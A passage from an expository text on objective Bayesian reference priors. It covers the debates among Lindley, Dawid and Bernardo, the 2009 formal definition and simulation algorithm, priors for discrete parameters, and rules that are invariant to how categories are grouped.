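By 1997 Lindley's basic objection was that a prior should come from what people know before they see the data, whereas a default prior comes from the model. He imagined two statisticians who have the same question about the same θ and the same knowledge, but data from different kinds of experiment. The method gives them different priors. Lindley blamed this on treating θ as a Greek letter and forgetting what it stands for, so that the binomial model has the same prior whether the trials are births or coin tosses. He also complained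 that a default prior leaves out the knowledge scientists bring from earlier experiments. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, treats the likelihood principle as a consequence of the basic role of probability in inference.

Kass and Wasserman mention the possible defence that the choice of design may itself be informative. A researcher who decides to wait for a fixed number of successes may well expect them to be rare, and the reference prior for that plan leans towards small θ. But the prior would be the same if the researcher had chosen the plan by tossing a coin, in which case the choice would give no information about θ.

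Dawid's comment went further. He concluded, to his great disappointment, that there could be no objective Bayesian theory. Any default prior that depends on the model breaks the likelihood principle, and because reference priors also depend on the question, their posteriors do not obey the ordinary rules of probability. He used the example of many normal means. Suppose, as in Stein's example, that there are 100 means and the squares of the observations sum to 200. The reference prior for the individual means then gives a probability below one in a million that the squares of the true means sum to at most 150, while the reference prior for the sum of squares gives about 97%. Dawid then imagined slightly changing the boundary of the region of means that meet this condition, so that the sum of squares no longer determined whether a point lay inside. The second prior would lose its justification,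 and the probability could jump.

### Bernardo's reply

Bernardo accepted most of the facts but disputed what they implied. He wrote that Dawid's argument would be devastating if reference priors were supposed to describe someone's unique beliefs, but that they are not. A reference posterior describes what one could say about a quantity if one's prior knowledge were such that the data dominated it. The prior knowledge that leaves the most to learn from observing twelve patients differs from the prior knowledge that leaves the most to learn from observing patients until three recover. Bernardo therefore expects the hypothetical knowledge, and with it the posterior, to change with the experiment.

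This answers the charge of incoherent belief, since two hypothetical people can hold different opinions without either contradicting themselves. It is less helpful to a reader who wants to know what three recoveries in twelve patients imply about the treatment. That reader has one state of knowledge, and it is not obvious why the researcher's plan should decide which hypothetical person's prior to use.

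The reply also weakens the use of the reference posterior as a benchmark. Our doctor's estimate is 0.44 under both plans, which is 0.17 above the benchmark if the number of patients was fixed and 0.20 above it if the researcher was waiting for the third recovery. By this measure her prior opinion contributed more in the second case, although her opinion and the evidence are the same in both.

Bernardo also had a practical reply. Models with many parameters are now routine, and nobody can state a considered opinion about all the parameters jointly, so people use a convenient prior that may contain strong assumptions they never notice. Lindley partly agreed. He thought reference priors might be a sensible substitute until statisticians had better ways to elicit opinions about many quantities at once, though he would rather have funded research on those methods. Bernardo added that most parameters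 in complex models have no physical meaning about which one could have an opinion. That is a fair point about a large hierarchical model, but it doesn't apply to the twelve patients, where θ has a plain meaning and it is fairly easy to state an opinion about it.

In the 2005 chapter Bernardo put more weight on consensus, arguing that scientists seldom begin an investigation unless they expect it to add substantially to what they know, so a prior that the data will dominate is a natural common starting point. Even a scientist with strong opinions will persuade colleagues more easily by using it. He also states there that the prior is always conditional on the experimental design. This works as long as the design is public, as it is for a clinical trial with a registered protocol. Bernardo (2010), *Integrated Objective Bayesian Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, still ties an objective prior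 to the assumed model and the quantity of interest.

Bernardo reads only the posterior as a probability distribution, but J. K. Ghosh, another of the 1997 commentators, offered a model in which the posterior can be improper too. Each observation is zero with probability 1/2, and otherwise comes from a normal distribution centred on θ. The reference prior is constant, so if every observation is zero, the posterior is also constant and therefore improper. Ghosh had used such models in a geological mapping problem. Bernardo answered that the zeros carry no information about θ, so the improper posterior correctly indicates that there is nothing to report.

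That seems right, but reading only the posterior as a probability has a drawback. If the prior is nobody's opinion, then the 3.9% in the table is a hypothetical person's degree of belief that the treatment helps more than half of patients, not any real person's.

### Convention instead of ignorance

Kass and Wasserman describe two views of priors chosen by formal rules. One is that they represent ignorance. The other, which Jeffreys came to hold, is that they are conventions, like the default settings of a computer program, which people use when they lack the information to choose something better. They found that by 1996 most of the literature had adopted the second view. Authors rarely defended a prior as truly noninformative and instead compared how several priors performed.

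Bernardo himself takes this side. His textbook with Adrian Smith states that "There is no 'objective' prior that represents ignorance". *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (Kamary and Robert, 2014) quotes the passage with approval and adds that the idea of a "true" prior is meaningless. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (Robert and Rousseau, 2018) calls the label "non informative" misleading and prefers "reference prior" as less judgemental.

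If the reference prior is a convention, it cannot be false, so the example of the twelve patients does not refute the method. The convention is still inconvenient, because users must know the stopping rule before they can look up the prior. Kass and Wasserman list this dependence among several problems that together call for caution. In practice they worry more about improper posteriors and about priors that dominate inference about some function of many parameters without anyone noticing.

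They also found a gap in the defence of reference priors as a tool for sensitivity analysis, the study of how far conclusions change with the prior. A standard method mixes the chosen prior with a small share, say 1%, of any other distribution and records the range of resulting posterior means. For normal data with a flat prior on the mean, the range is infinite. The flat prior is the limit of uniform distributions over wider and wider intervals, whose density near the data falls towards zero. The 1% then dominates the posterior, wherever it is placed. Another method gives finite ranges, but it considers an unrealistically small set of alternatives. A reference posterior can therefore be one point of comparison for a subjective analysis, as Bernardo proposed, but these methods cannot measure its own sensitivity to the prior.

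Kamary and Robert provide some evidence for Bernardo's warning about convenient priors. They used 200 Swiss banknotes to estimate how the probability that a note is counterfeit depends on its length, in a model with an intercept and a slope. Independent normal priors centred on zero gave the results below. Other authors had chosen the spread of 25 to express a lack of information.

| Prior standard deviation of both coefficients | Posterior mean of the slope |
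|---|---|
| 10 | −0.016 |
| 25 | −0.088 |
| 100 | −0.640 |
| 900 | −1.106 |

The maximum likelihood estimate of the slope is −1.09. The notes are about 215 millimetres long, so a slope near −1.1 requires an intercept near 237, which a prior centred on zero with a spread of 10 or 25 practically rules out. The Jeffreys prior, a flat prior and a normal prior scaled to the lengths all gave slopes between −1.10 and −1.11. Kamary and Robert did not try a reference prior in Bernardo's sense, but the example supports Bernardo's claim that a casually chosen prior can be worse than one chosen by a formal rule.

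With 200 notes and two coefficients, though, there were enough data for any of the formal rules to work. Kass and Wasserman think such rules are reasonable in that situation, but consider it dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters. The choice between the two priors for the twelve patients also matters most when there are few successes.

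## The formal definition of 2009 and how to compute a reference prior

Many reference priors are improper, and for thirty years the theory was weakest for these priors. An improper prior does not give a probability distribution for the data, so the expected information, which is an average over that distribution, is undefined. Bernardo and Berger had worked around this with sequences of bounded parameter ranges and partly heuristic arguments. *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) gave a general definition, with proofs, for models with one continuous parameter.

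Berger, Bernardo and Sun began with the usual practical argument for improper priors. Every real quantity has bounds, but often we know only that they are wide. Ignoring them does no harm if the answer is nearly the same as with any very wide bounds. The new definition makes this requirement a condition that one can check.

### When ignoring the bounds does no harm

Let π be an improper prior, and take a sequence of bounded ranges Θ₁, Θ₂, … that widen until they cover every possible value. For a rate, they might run from 1/1000 to 1000, then from one in a million to a million, so that they stay clear of zero as well as infinity. On the range Θᵢ, we rescale π to a total of one and get a proper prior πᵢ. Its posterior is the formal posterior (the one that Bayes's theorem gives with π itself), cut off at the ends of the range and rescaled. The KL divergence between the two is therefore simple:

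D( πᵢ(θ | x) ‖ π(θ | x) ) = −log P(Θᵢ | x)

Here P(Θᵢ | x) is the formal posterior probability of the range. As the range widens, this probability tends to one, so the divergence tends to zero. Every improper prior with a proper posterior therefore passes the test for any fixed data set, which makes the test too weak.

A 1985 example by Fraser, Monette and Ng shows why. The parameter θ is a positive whole number. We observe one number x, which is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down (for θ = 1, that last value counts as 1). If θ = 5, for example, x is 2, 10 or 11.

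Suppose the walk ends at 10, so the walker started at 5, 20 or 21. Under a flat prior, each of these has posterior probability 1/3, so the probability that the walker started at 20 or 21 and stepped back is 2/3. But walkers step back only one time in three, wherever they start. The set {2x, 2x + 1} has posterior probability 2/3 for every x, but contains the true starting point in only 1/3 of repetitions, or in none if θ = 1.

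If the starting points are limited to the numbers from 1 to i, the restricted posterior for any given x is identical to the formal one once i is greater than 2x, so the flat prior passes the test above. But about half of the data that the restricted prior predicts are larger than i/2. These data cannot come from a step back, which would have begun outside the range. The restricted posterior therefore gives the true starting point probability 1, while the formal posterior gives it 1/3, and the divergence is log 3, or 1.10. For the other half of the data it is zero, so the average is ½ log 3, or 0.55, however large i is. Berger and colleagues print the limit as log 3, which is the value for the larger outcomes alone. Either way, a flat prior on all the junctions is a poor approximation to a flat prior on a long finite list of them.

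Their remedy is to require that the divergence vanish on average over the data:

∫ pᵢ(x) D( πᵢ(θ | x) ‖ π(θ | x) ) dx → 0

where pᵢ(x) is the distribution of the data that πᵢ predicts. A prior is permissible if its posterior is proper for every data set and this average tends to zero for some sequence of ranges.

In the example, the prior 1/θ is permissible. If the step ends at 10, the weights of 5, 20 and 21 are 1/5, 1/20 and 1/21, which gives a step back a probability of 0.33, in line with how often it happens. When starting points are limited to the first million junctions, the average divergence is about 0.03, and it keeps falling as the limit grows. The flat prior fails because the number of junctions doubles with each step outwards, so each generation gets twice the weight of the one before. With 1/θ, the generations get nearly equal weight.

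The subjectivists had objected to averaging over data that nobody observed. Berger and colleagues concede that some Bayesians may find it odd here too. They defend it by arguing that a reference prior belongs to a model and should work well when people use it with that model repeatedly.

### Priors that pass and priors that fail

Many familiar priors are permissible. Suppose θ only shifts the distribution of a single observation, so that the error t = x − θ has a fixed density f(t). The flat prior is then permissible if, for some ε > 0, |t|^(1+ε) f(t) tends to zero as |t| grows. The normal and Cauchy distributions satisfy this condition. Taking logarithms turns a scale parameter into a shift, so 1/θ is permissible for waiting times and in the example of the visitor who waits for buses. In these models the divergence is large only when the estimate of θ is near one end of the range, which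 becomes less probable as the range widens.

The flat prior is not permissible when the tails are extremely heavy. Berger and colleagues give the density f(t) = 1/[t (log t)²] for t above e, for which the chance of an error greater than t is 1/log t. One error in 14 exceeds a million, and one in 230 exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. The flat prior still gives intervals with exact coverage, as it does whenever the parameter only shifts the density, but the average divergence is infinite on every range at least one unit long. Exact coverage is therefore not enough to make a prior permissible. Berger and colleagues suggest that in such a model one may have to consider the parameter's real bounds. They suspect, but have not proved, that a second observation would make the flat prior permissible. The average divergence never rises with the sample size, so it is enough to check the smallest sample that gives a proper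 posterior.

A mixture of two normal distributions causes more serious trouble. Each observation has probability 1/2 of coming from a normal distribution centred on θ and otherwise comes from one centred on zero. Both have standard deviation 1, and we don't know which one produced each observation. With n observations, the probability that none came from the distribution centred on θ is 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in a million for 20 observations but does not depend on θ. For any given data, the likelihood therefore stays above a fixed positive number however large θ becomes, so its integral over all θ is infinite. This means the flat prior gives an improper posterior for every data set. The Jeffreys prior has a minimum of 0.5 at θ = 0 and rises towards 0.71 on either side. Because it never gets close to zero, it fails in the same way.

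The posterior is improper even when the data are informative about θ. If ten observations lie near 0 and ten near 8, for example, θ is plainly close to 8. Bernardo's reply to J. K. Ghosh, who raised a similar example in 1997, therefore does not work here, because he argued that an improper posterior is the right result when the data contain no information about θ. The Jeffreys prior has the most missing information on any bounded range, so it is the only candidate for a reference prior. It is not permissible, so the model has no reference prior. Berger and colleagues know of no natural objective prior for this problem, apart from priors that depend on the data.

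### The definition

A reference prior must be permissible, and it must leave at least as much missing information as any rival on every bounded range. Let Θ₀ be such a range, and let π₀ and p₀ be the reference prior and a rival p, each cut off at the ends of Θ₀ and rescaled to a total of one. Then

lim [ I_k(π₀) − I_k(p₀) ] ≥ 0 as k → ∞

where I_k is the expected information from k repetitions of the whole experiment. The rivals are usually all the continuous, positive functions that give proper posteriors.

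Because the inequality must hold on every range, a researcher who knows the bounds can restrict the reference prior to the range between them. If a source is known to click between 1 and 10 times a minute, the prior is proportional to 1/θ on that range and gives probability 1/2 to rates below about 3.16 clicks a minute.

Berger and colleagues consider the condition on missing information considerably more important than permissibility. *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework* (2016), which adapts the method to problems where one estimates the prior from data, goes further by treating missing information as the defining property and permissibility as a technicality for improper priors.

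The walker example shows that the two conditions can conflict. On a finite list of values, the uniform prior always has the most missing information. The flat prior therefore has more missing information than 1/θ on every finite list of junctions, but it is not permissible, so no prior meets both conditions. The 2009 theory covers only continuous parameters, so this doesn't contradict it, but choosing a prior by missing information alone would give the one with the bad coverage.

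### An explicit formula

The definition gives a way to check a prior but not a way to find one. For that, Berger and colleagues proved the formula that Bernardo had reached heuristically in 1979:

π(θ) = lim f_k(θ) / f_k(θ₀) as k → ∞

f_k(θ) = exp { ∫ p(x | θ) log π*(θ | x) dx }

As before, x stands for the results of all k repetitions and θ₀ is any fixed point inside the parameter's range. The posterior π*(θ | x) comes from a starting prior π*, which can be any positive continuous function whose posteriors are proper and concentrate on the true value as data accumulate. The theorem requires that f_k be continuous, that the ratio f_k(θ)/f_k(θ₀) either move in one direction as k grows or stay below a function with a finite integral on every bounded range, and that the limit be permissible. It does not require the posterior to become normal.

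The proof starts from the heuristic argument's formula for the expected information, which is the logarithm of the total of f_k minus the KL divergence of the prior from the rescaled f_k. It adds two terms that the heuristic argument had treated as approximation error. They measure how much the posterior changes when we replace p by π* and when we remove the bounds. Both tend to zero, because with enough data the posterior concentrates around the true value whatever the prior and the bounds. This leaves the KL term as the only one that depends on the prior, and it tends to zero for the limit of f_k, so no other prior can do better.

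When a parameter only shifts the data, the reference prior is flat, and the formula shows this without calculation. With a flat π*, the average logarithm of the posterior density at the true value is the same wherever that value is, so f_k is constant. This holds for normal errors and also for errors with density e^(−t) for t ≥ 0, where the posterior never becomes normal.

Moving θ₀ multiplies the whole prior by a constant, which cancels from a posterior but not from a comparison of models. Suppose a single observation with standard deviation 1 equals 2, and we compare a model with mean zero to one with an unknown mean. With a flat prior of height c on the unknown mean, the data favour the second model by 18.5c to 1. If c = 1, that is strong support, but if c = 0.01, the data favour the zero mean by 5.4 to 1. The formula does not determine c. Salmerón, Cano and Robert, in *On Integral Priors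 for Multiple Comparison in Bayesian Model Selection*, address this by replacing each model's improper prior with an average of posteriors, each based on an imaginary data set simulated from a rival model and just large enough to make the posterior proper.

### An interval with two moving ends

The formula is most useful where Fisher information doesn't help. Suppose each observation is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ and θ², with θ greater than 1. The range of possible data depends on θ, so the theory behind Jeffreys's rule does not apply. In 1997 Ghosal and Samanta found a general rule for models in which this range only grows or only shrinks as θ increases, as with the buses, but it does not cover this model, because both ends of the interval move up.

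After k observations, let a be the smallest and b the largest. Then θ must lie between √b and a. The two gaps, a − θ and θ − √b, shrink in proportion to 1/k. For large k they are independent and follow exponential distributions with means (θ² − θ)/k and (θ² − θ)/(2θk). Starting from a flat π*, the posterior density between √b and a is proportional to 1/(θ² − θ)^k. One then takes the logarithm of its height at the true value and averages over the two gaps. The result is

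π(θ) ∝ (2θ − 1) / [θ(θ − 1)] × exp { ψ( 2θ/(2θ − 1) ) }

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

The first factor is the proportional rate at which the interval lengthens as θ grows. For the buses, where the interval runs from 0 to θ, the prior is just this rate, 1/θ. Here both ends of the interval move with θ, and the exponential factor corrects for that. This factor falls from 1.53 when θ is just above 1 to 0.56 when θ is very large. The prior is about 11 times as high at θ = 1.1 as at θ = 2, because observations between 1.1 and 1.21 determine θ much more tightly than observations between 2 and 4.

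### Computing the prior by simulation

Few models allow such a derivation, but the formula also works numerically for any one-parameter model from which a computer can generate data. Bernardo's 2005 chapter and the 2009 paper describe the same algorithm:

1. Choose a moderate number of repetitions k, a number of samples m, and a starting prior π*, for example a constant.
2. Pick a value of θ and simulate m samples of k observations each, with that value as the true one.
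3. For each sample, multiply the likelihood by π* and integrate over θ numerically. Divide by this integral to get the posterior density at the chosen value, and take its logarithm.
4. Average the m logarithms and take the exponential. This is the reference prior at the chosen value, up to a constant.
5. Repeat from step 2 for other values of θ, and interpolate between the results if a smooth curve is needed.

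Bernardo tested it on waiting times, for which the exact answer is 1/θ. He used nine values of θ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.05 to 20, with 500 samples of 25 waiting times at each. The nine points followed the exact curve. This was an easy test, because with a constant starting prior f_k is proportional to 1/θ for every k, so using more than 25 repetitions would not improve the approximation. The only error, about 3% per point, comes from the random samples.

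The interval from θ to θ² was a harder test. Berger and colleagues ran the algorithm with 1000 samples of 500 observations at nine values of θ before they had the exact formula. The points seemed to lie on the curve 1/(θ − 1), so they wrongly guessed that this was the prior. The ratio of the true prior to 1/(θ − 1) falls only from 1.53 to 1.12 over the range of θ. They report that the simulated points matched the exact formula to four decimal places. That is closer than 1000 independent samples would normally allow, because chance alone should move each point by about 3%. The wrong guess would have done little harm in practice, but it shows that simulation is better for finding a usable prior than for discovering its formula.

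The calculation is shorter when a single estimate of θ contains all the information about θ in a large sample. We can then set the estimate equal to the true value and use the height of the posterior at that point. For k bus waits that height is (k − 1)/θ, which gives the prior 1/θ again without any averaging.

Berger and colleagues used this shortcut to check a simulation for the triangular distribution, whose density rises in a straight line from zero at 0 to a peak at θ, then falls in a straight line to zero at 1. They simulated 2500 samples of 2000 observations at 13 values of θ, and the resulting points lay almost exactly on the Beta(1/2, 1/2) density, which is the Jeffreys prior for a coin's probability of heads. The shortcut gave the same prior, though they did not prove that their estimate captures all the information in the sample about θ.

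They present this as a model with no Jeffreys prior, because the Fisher information comes out negative. They get a negative value because they compute it as minus the average second derivative of log p(x | θ). This equals the average squared slope only when log p(x | θ) is smooth in θ, and here it has a kink at θ = x. The average squared slope is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], the same as for a coin toss, and applying Jeffreys's rule to it gives exactly the curve in the simulation.

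The algorithm computes the prior at one value of θ at a time and works only for models with a single parameter. Some later methods instead train a neural network to represent the whole prior. Berger and colleagues found no counterpart to their explicit formula for models with several parameters. Every generalisation they tried brought back limits over bounded ranges, which they had hoped to avoid. The method for nuisance parameters, which takes parameters one at a time, therefore still needs these ranges to be chosen carefully, as they were for the product of two means.

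### Properties that follow from the definition

Several properties now have short proofs. A one-to-one change of parameter leaves the expected information of every prior the same, as does replacing the data with a sufficient statistic, so the same prior still maximises it. A statistician who has only the total of the waiting times therefore gets the same reference prior as one who has the full list.

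Jaynes's argument about the two clocks then carries over to shifts, so a parameter that only shifts the data must have a flat reference prior if it has a reference prior at all. It also follows that every model with one continuous parameter has a scale on which its reference prior is uniform. Integrating the prior gives that scale, which is log θ for waiting times.

It also follows from the definition that the prior does not depend on the number of independent observations. Repeating an experiment with n observations k times gives nk single observations, so the comparison between π₀ and p₀ uses every nth term of the sequence for single observations and has the same limit. The proof fails for dependent observations, such as n measurements with an unknown correlation θ between them, because repeating the experiment gives k separate groups of n instead of one long series.

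### Unknown whole numbers

Some unknowns can only be whole numbers, such as the number of fish in a lake. On a finite list of values, the reference prior is uniform, and extending this rule to all the whole numbers would give a flat prior. However, Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2012), in *Objective Priors for Discrete Parameter Spaces*, argue that a constant prior is questionable when the values have some structure. Population sizes have such structure, since 1000 fish and 1001 fish are almost the same hypothesis, whereas one fish and two fish are not. The uniform rule ignores this because unlimited data would distinguish any two values, however similar.

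They place the problem inside a continuous one with the same structure and apply the usual method there. For example, suppose a survey detects each of N animals with known probability p and counts r of them. The estimate r/p has a standard deviation of √(N(1 − p)/p), which is proportional to √N. If we let N take any positive value, the reference prior is proportional to 1/√N, and we can then use the same formula for whole-number values of N. With p = 0.1 and three animals seen, the posterior mean of N is about 34, compared with 39 under a flat prior.

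The Galápagos turtles need a different continuous problem. We can treat the N turtles on the island as N draws from a process that produces the feature with unknown probability θ. Giving θ its Jeffreys prior then implies a prior for R, the number of turtles with the feature. This prior, which Jeffreys suggested in 1946, is highest at R = 0 and R = N. If there are 10,000 turtles and all 225 examined have the feature, the probability that all 10,000 have it is 0.15. The uniform prior on R gave 0.023, and making "all or not all" the quantity of interest gave 0.996.

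Berger and colleagues explore four ways of building the continuous problem and apply them to five models, including one for the size of a population. Their recommended priors for three of the five were new. The drawback is that the model and the quantity of interest no longer determine the prior by themselves, because the analyst must also judge which continuous problem preserves the important structure.

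Ecologists often meet such unknowns. *Objective Bayesian Estimation for the Number of Species* (Barger and Bunge, 2010) derives both a reference prior and a Jeffreys prior for the number of species in a population, including those that the sample missed. Both joint priors factor into one part for the number of species and one for the parameters that describe how common the species are, which justifies using independent priors for the two. *Objective Bayesian analysis for a capture–recapture model* (Xu, Sun and He, 2013) studies surveys that catch, mark and release animals on several occasions, with a different chance of capture on each. It combines a prior for the population size N, based on large-sample theory, with the Jeffreys prior for the chances of capture. In the paper's simulations, this combined prior had advantages over ad hoc noninformative priors.

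## Rules that give the same answer however outcomes are grouped

The reference prior is uniform on a finite list of hypotheses, so the probability of any one hypothesis depends on how the list is drawn up. Several statisticians and philosophers have asked for rules under which merging the other outcomes into larger groups (coarse-graining) or splitting them into smaller ones (refining) leaves an event's probability unchanged. The same demand can apply to trials. Under it, a seismologist who has watched a region for ten years should make the same forecast whether she treats the record as one trial or ten.

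### Adding up the weights

Suppose each observation falls into one of m categories, with unknown probabilities θ₁, …, θₘ that sum to one. The standard priors for this model are the Dirichlet distributions, whose density is proportional to

θ₁^(a₁−1) θ₂^(a₂−1) ⋯ θₘ^(aₘ−1)

With two categories these are the beta distributions. Each weight aᵢ acts like a count of earlier observations in category i. If category i has come up nᵢ times in n observations, the probability that the next observation falls into it is

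(nᵢ + aᵢ) / (n + a₁ + … + aₘ)

If three probabilities θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ have a Dirichlet prior with weights a₁, a₂ and a₃, then θ₁ and θ₂ + θ₃ have one with weights a₁ and a₂ + a₃. Counts also add when categories are merged, so someone who keeps to a single Dirichlet prior gives category 1 the same probability whether or not they merge the others. That probability can change under rules that set the weights afresh for each list of categories. The uniform prior gives every category a weight of 1 and Jeffreys's general rule gives each a weight of 1/2, so under both rules the total weight grows with the number of categories.

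*Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* (De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur, 2007) uses the example of a biologist looking for frogs in the Amazon forest. Suppose the first three frogs all belong to species 1. The biologist may have listed two categories, "species 1" and "any other species", or 1000 species by name. The table gives the probability that the next frog also belongs to species 1.

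| Prior | 2 categories | 1000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, weight 1 each | 4/5 = 0.800 | 4/1003 = 0.004 |
| Jeffreys, weight 1/2 each | 3.5/4 = 0.875 | 3.5/503 = 0.007 |
| Haldane, weight 0 each | 1 | 1 |
| Reference prior for species 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

The uniform prior on the proportions of 1000 species gives the proportion of species 1 a Beta(1, 999) distribution. This has the same effect as 999 imaginary frogs of other species, so three real frogs carry little weight in comparison.

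Haldane's prior gives every category a weight of zero, so merged categories also have zero weight and the probability of any group is its observed frequency. The posterior is improper whenever a category is empty, so the 1s in the table are limits as the weights approach zero. Berger and colleagues point out that a table with very many categories is virtually certain to have an empty one.

### Putting one category first

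The last row comes from the ordered prior that Berger and Bernardo derived in 1992. One can classify a frog by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Does it belong to species 1? If not, does it belong to species 2? Let ξⱼ be the probability of a yes to question j when all the earlier answers were no. The Fisher information about ξⱼ from one frog is that of a coin toss, multiplied by the probability that the question comes up at all:

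(1−ξ₁)(1−ξ₂) ⋯ (1−ξⱼ₋₁) / [ξⱼ(1−ξⱼ)]

The multiplier does not involve ξⱼ, so the reference prior makes the ξ's independent and gives each a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. The first, ξ₁, is the probability of species 1. Its prior does not depend on how many questions follow, and the way the other frogs divide among the other species gives no information about it. If n₁ of n frogs are of species 1, the probability that the next one is too is (n₁ + 1/2)/(n + 1), however many species are on the list.

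This prior does not treat the categories symmetrically. Before any data, it gives species 1 a probability of 1/2, species 2 a probability of 1/4 and species 3 a probability of 1/8. Species 1000 gets less than one in 10³⁰⁰, only because it is listed last. This is absurd for questions about species 1000, though the prior is harmless for questions about species 1. It makes sense for all the categories together only when they have a natural order, and Berger and colleagues recommend it for such cases. Their examples are exam grades, survey answers that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and survival times in whole years, where ξⱼ is the chance of dying in year j after surviving the years before it.

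To ask about species 2, the biologist has to start again with species 2 at the head of the list. If she does this for every species, each of the 999 she has not seen gets a probability of 0.125. Merging the other species leaves each answer unchanged, but the thousand answers add up to 125.75, so they cannot all belong to one probability distribution.

### Why a single probability function cannot meet the demand

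Norton (2006) argues in *Ignorance and Indifference* that the failure to add up is unavoidable, using an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes. If we know only that a book's cover is red, blue or black, we have no reason to favour any colour, so we give all three the same degree of belief. We could equally have divided the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and given those two the same degree. Since "red" has the same degree of belief in both lists, "blue or black" has the same degree as "blue" alone. Probabilities add, so these degrees of belief could be probabilities only if they were all zero, the value for a contradiction.

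Norton concedes that one might resist this argument by insisting that only one of the two lists is right, so he gives another that does not depend on merging. A message about "land" and "sea" will arrive in code, and there are two code books. Both number the sixteen logical combinations of "land" and "sea", but in opposite orders, so the number that means "sea" in one book means "not sea" in the other. Someone wholly ignorant has no reason to change any degree of belief on learning that the other book is in use. So "sea" and "not sea" have the same degree of belief, and the same holds for every other statement and its negation. Norton's only other assumption is that a statement never has less support than one that implies it. Together, these imply that every statement that is neither certain nor impossible has the same degree of belief.

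He concludes that complete ignorance is a definite state of mind but not a probability distribution. He doubts that any prior deserves Jaynes's name "ignorance prior" and welcomes the growing use of terms such as "reference prior". However, he shows that this state of ignorance is incompatible with both the addition rule for probabilities and updating by Bayes's theorem, so it is unclear how anyone in it could learn from data.

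The reference method comes surprisingly close to Norton's state. Before any data, it gives a probability of 1/2 that the next frog will be in any group containing some but not all of the species, provided that the group is the quantity of interest. Bernardo avoids a contradiction by treating each answer as part of a separate analysis.

De Cooman and colleagues kept the requirement that grouping must not change the answer, but used lower and upper probabilities instead of single probabilities. An event's lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens. Its upper probability is one minus the lower probability of the opposite event. Their condition, representation insensitivity, requires predictions about the next observation to stay the same when categories are merged, renamed or swapped. The lower probability of an event can then depend only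 on the number of observations so far and how many of them were cases of the event.

Suppose a list has at least three species, and two of them have not been seen yet. Seeing the first, seeing the second and seeing either one are all events with no cases so far, so the condition gives them the same lower probability v. Someone who will pay v for a bet on each species must be willing to pay at least 2v for a bet that wins if either is seen. So v is at least 2v, which means v = 0. Before the first observation, this applies to every uncertain event and its complement, so each has lower probability 0 and upper probability 1, and no single probability can satisfy the condition.

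Once there are data, only one rule that assigns a single probability to each event gives the same answer however outcomes are grouped. Probabilities that depend only on counts, and that add, must be proportional to the counts, so the probability of an event seen k times in n observations is k/n. This is the prediction from Haldane's prior. De Cooman and colleagues consider it too closely tied to the data, because a biologist who has seen three frogs of one species would have to bet at any odds that the next one will be the same. They also show that these predictions fit only one opinion about the whole sequence, which is certainty that all the observations will be alike and complete ignorance of what they will be.

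### Haldane's prior for any number of categories

A different argument for zero weights appears in Terenin and Draper (2017), *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions*. They extend the reasoning by which Jaynes had reached the Haldane prior for a coin. Instead of demanding that merging make no difference, they multiply the category probabilities by any positive constants c₁, …, cₚ and rescale them to a total of one:

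θᵢ → cᵢθᵢ / (c₁θ₁ + … + cₚθₚ)

In Jaynes's story of the newspaper readers, this is what Bayes's theorem does to each reader's opinions when they all receive the same piece of evidence. Someone completely ignorant of the θ's is equally ignorant of the rescaled ones, so the prior should be the same function for both. Changing variables gives the equation

π(θ) = π(rescaled θ) × c₁c₂⋯cₚ / (c₁θ₁ + … + cₚθₚ)^p

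To solve the equation, let every θ equal 1/p and choose constants that sum to one. The rescaled probabilities then equal the constants, the denominator is (1/p)^p, and the left-hand side is a fixed number. So π(c₁, …, cₚ) must be proportional to 1/(c₁c₂⋯cₚ). The Dirichlet prior with zero weights is therefore the only density with this invariance.

Terenin and Draper extend the result to measurements that can take any real value. Zero weights are awkward to define there, so they use a Dirichlet process, a prior on whole distributions, with an arbitrarily small total weight ε. In the limit as ε goes to zero, the posterior gives probability only to values already observed. They connect this to the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, and mention an application to online-commerce trials, one of which had a sample in the tens of millions.

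Giving unseen values no probability matters little with samples of that size, but with three frogs it decides the answer. A very small ε also amounts to a strong opinion before the data arrive. If ε is 0.01, the probability that the second observation repeats the first is over 99%, whatever the categories are. Terenin and Draper judge a prior only by its invariance before any data arrive, and contrast this with Bernardo, who judges it by its effect on the posterior. By Bernardo's standard a prior with a very small ε does badly, as the Haldane prior did for a coin.

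### Using a whole set of priors

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way out in 1996, which de Cooman and colleagues describe. Walley's name for the demand was representation invariance. If we draw balls from an urn, the prediction for "red or green" should not depend on whether we had listed red and green separately or as one category. He met the demand by using many Dirichlet priors at once. All of them have the same total weight s, and they divide it among the categories in every possible way. Each prior gives its own probability that the next observation falls in category 1, and together these fill the interval

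from n₁/(n+s) to (n₁+s)/(n+s)

The lower end comes from priors that give almost no weight to category 1, and the upper end from priors that give it almost all the weight. Merging other categories only changes how they share the rest of s, so the interval does not depend on the list of categories.

With s = 1 and three frogs seen, all of species 1, the probability that the next frog is also species 1 lies between 0.75 and 1, whether there are 2 species or 1000. For a species not yet seen, the interval is 0 to 0.25. Before any data, every interval runs from 0 to 1, as de Cooman and colleagues showed it must. After 100 frogs, each interval is about 0.01 wide.

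The reference answer for a category of interest is (n₁ + 1/2)/(n + 1), the midpoint of Walley's interval for s = 1. In the table above it is 0.875. When all the categories matter, Berger and colleagues recommend a compromise that divides a total weight of 1 equally among the m categories. This gives a single prior from Walley's set, but its answer falls from 0.875 with two categories to 0.750 with 1000.

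The demand for invariance does not determine s. If s is 2, the interval for the next frog widens to 0.6 to 1, and its midpoint is Laplace's 0.8. De Cooman and colleagues describe s as the ratio of the upper probability of an event never seen to the lower probability of an event seen once, so a larger s means more caution about drawing conclusions from small counts. Invariance does not guarantee learning either, which de Cooman and colleagues say needs a "leap of faith". A person who keeps the interval from 0 to 1 for every uncertain event, whatever the data, also satisfies the demand.

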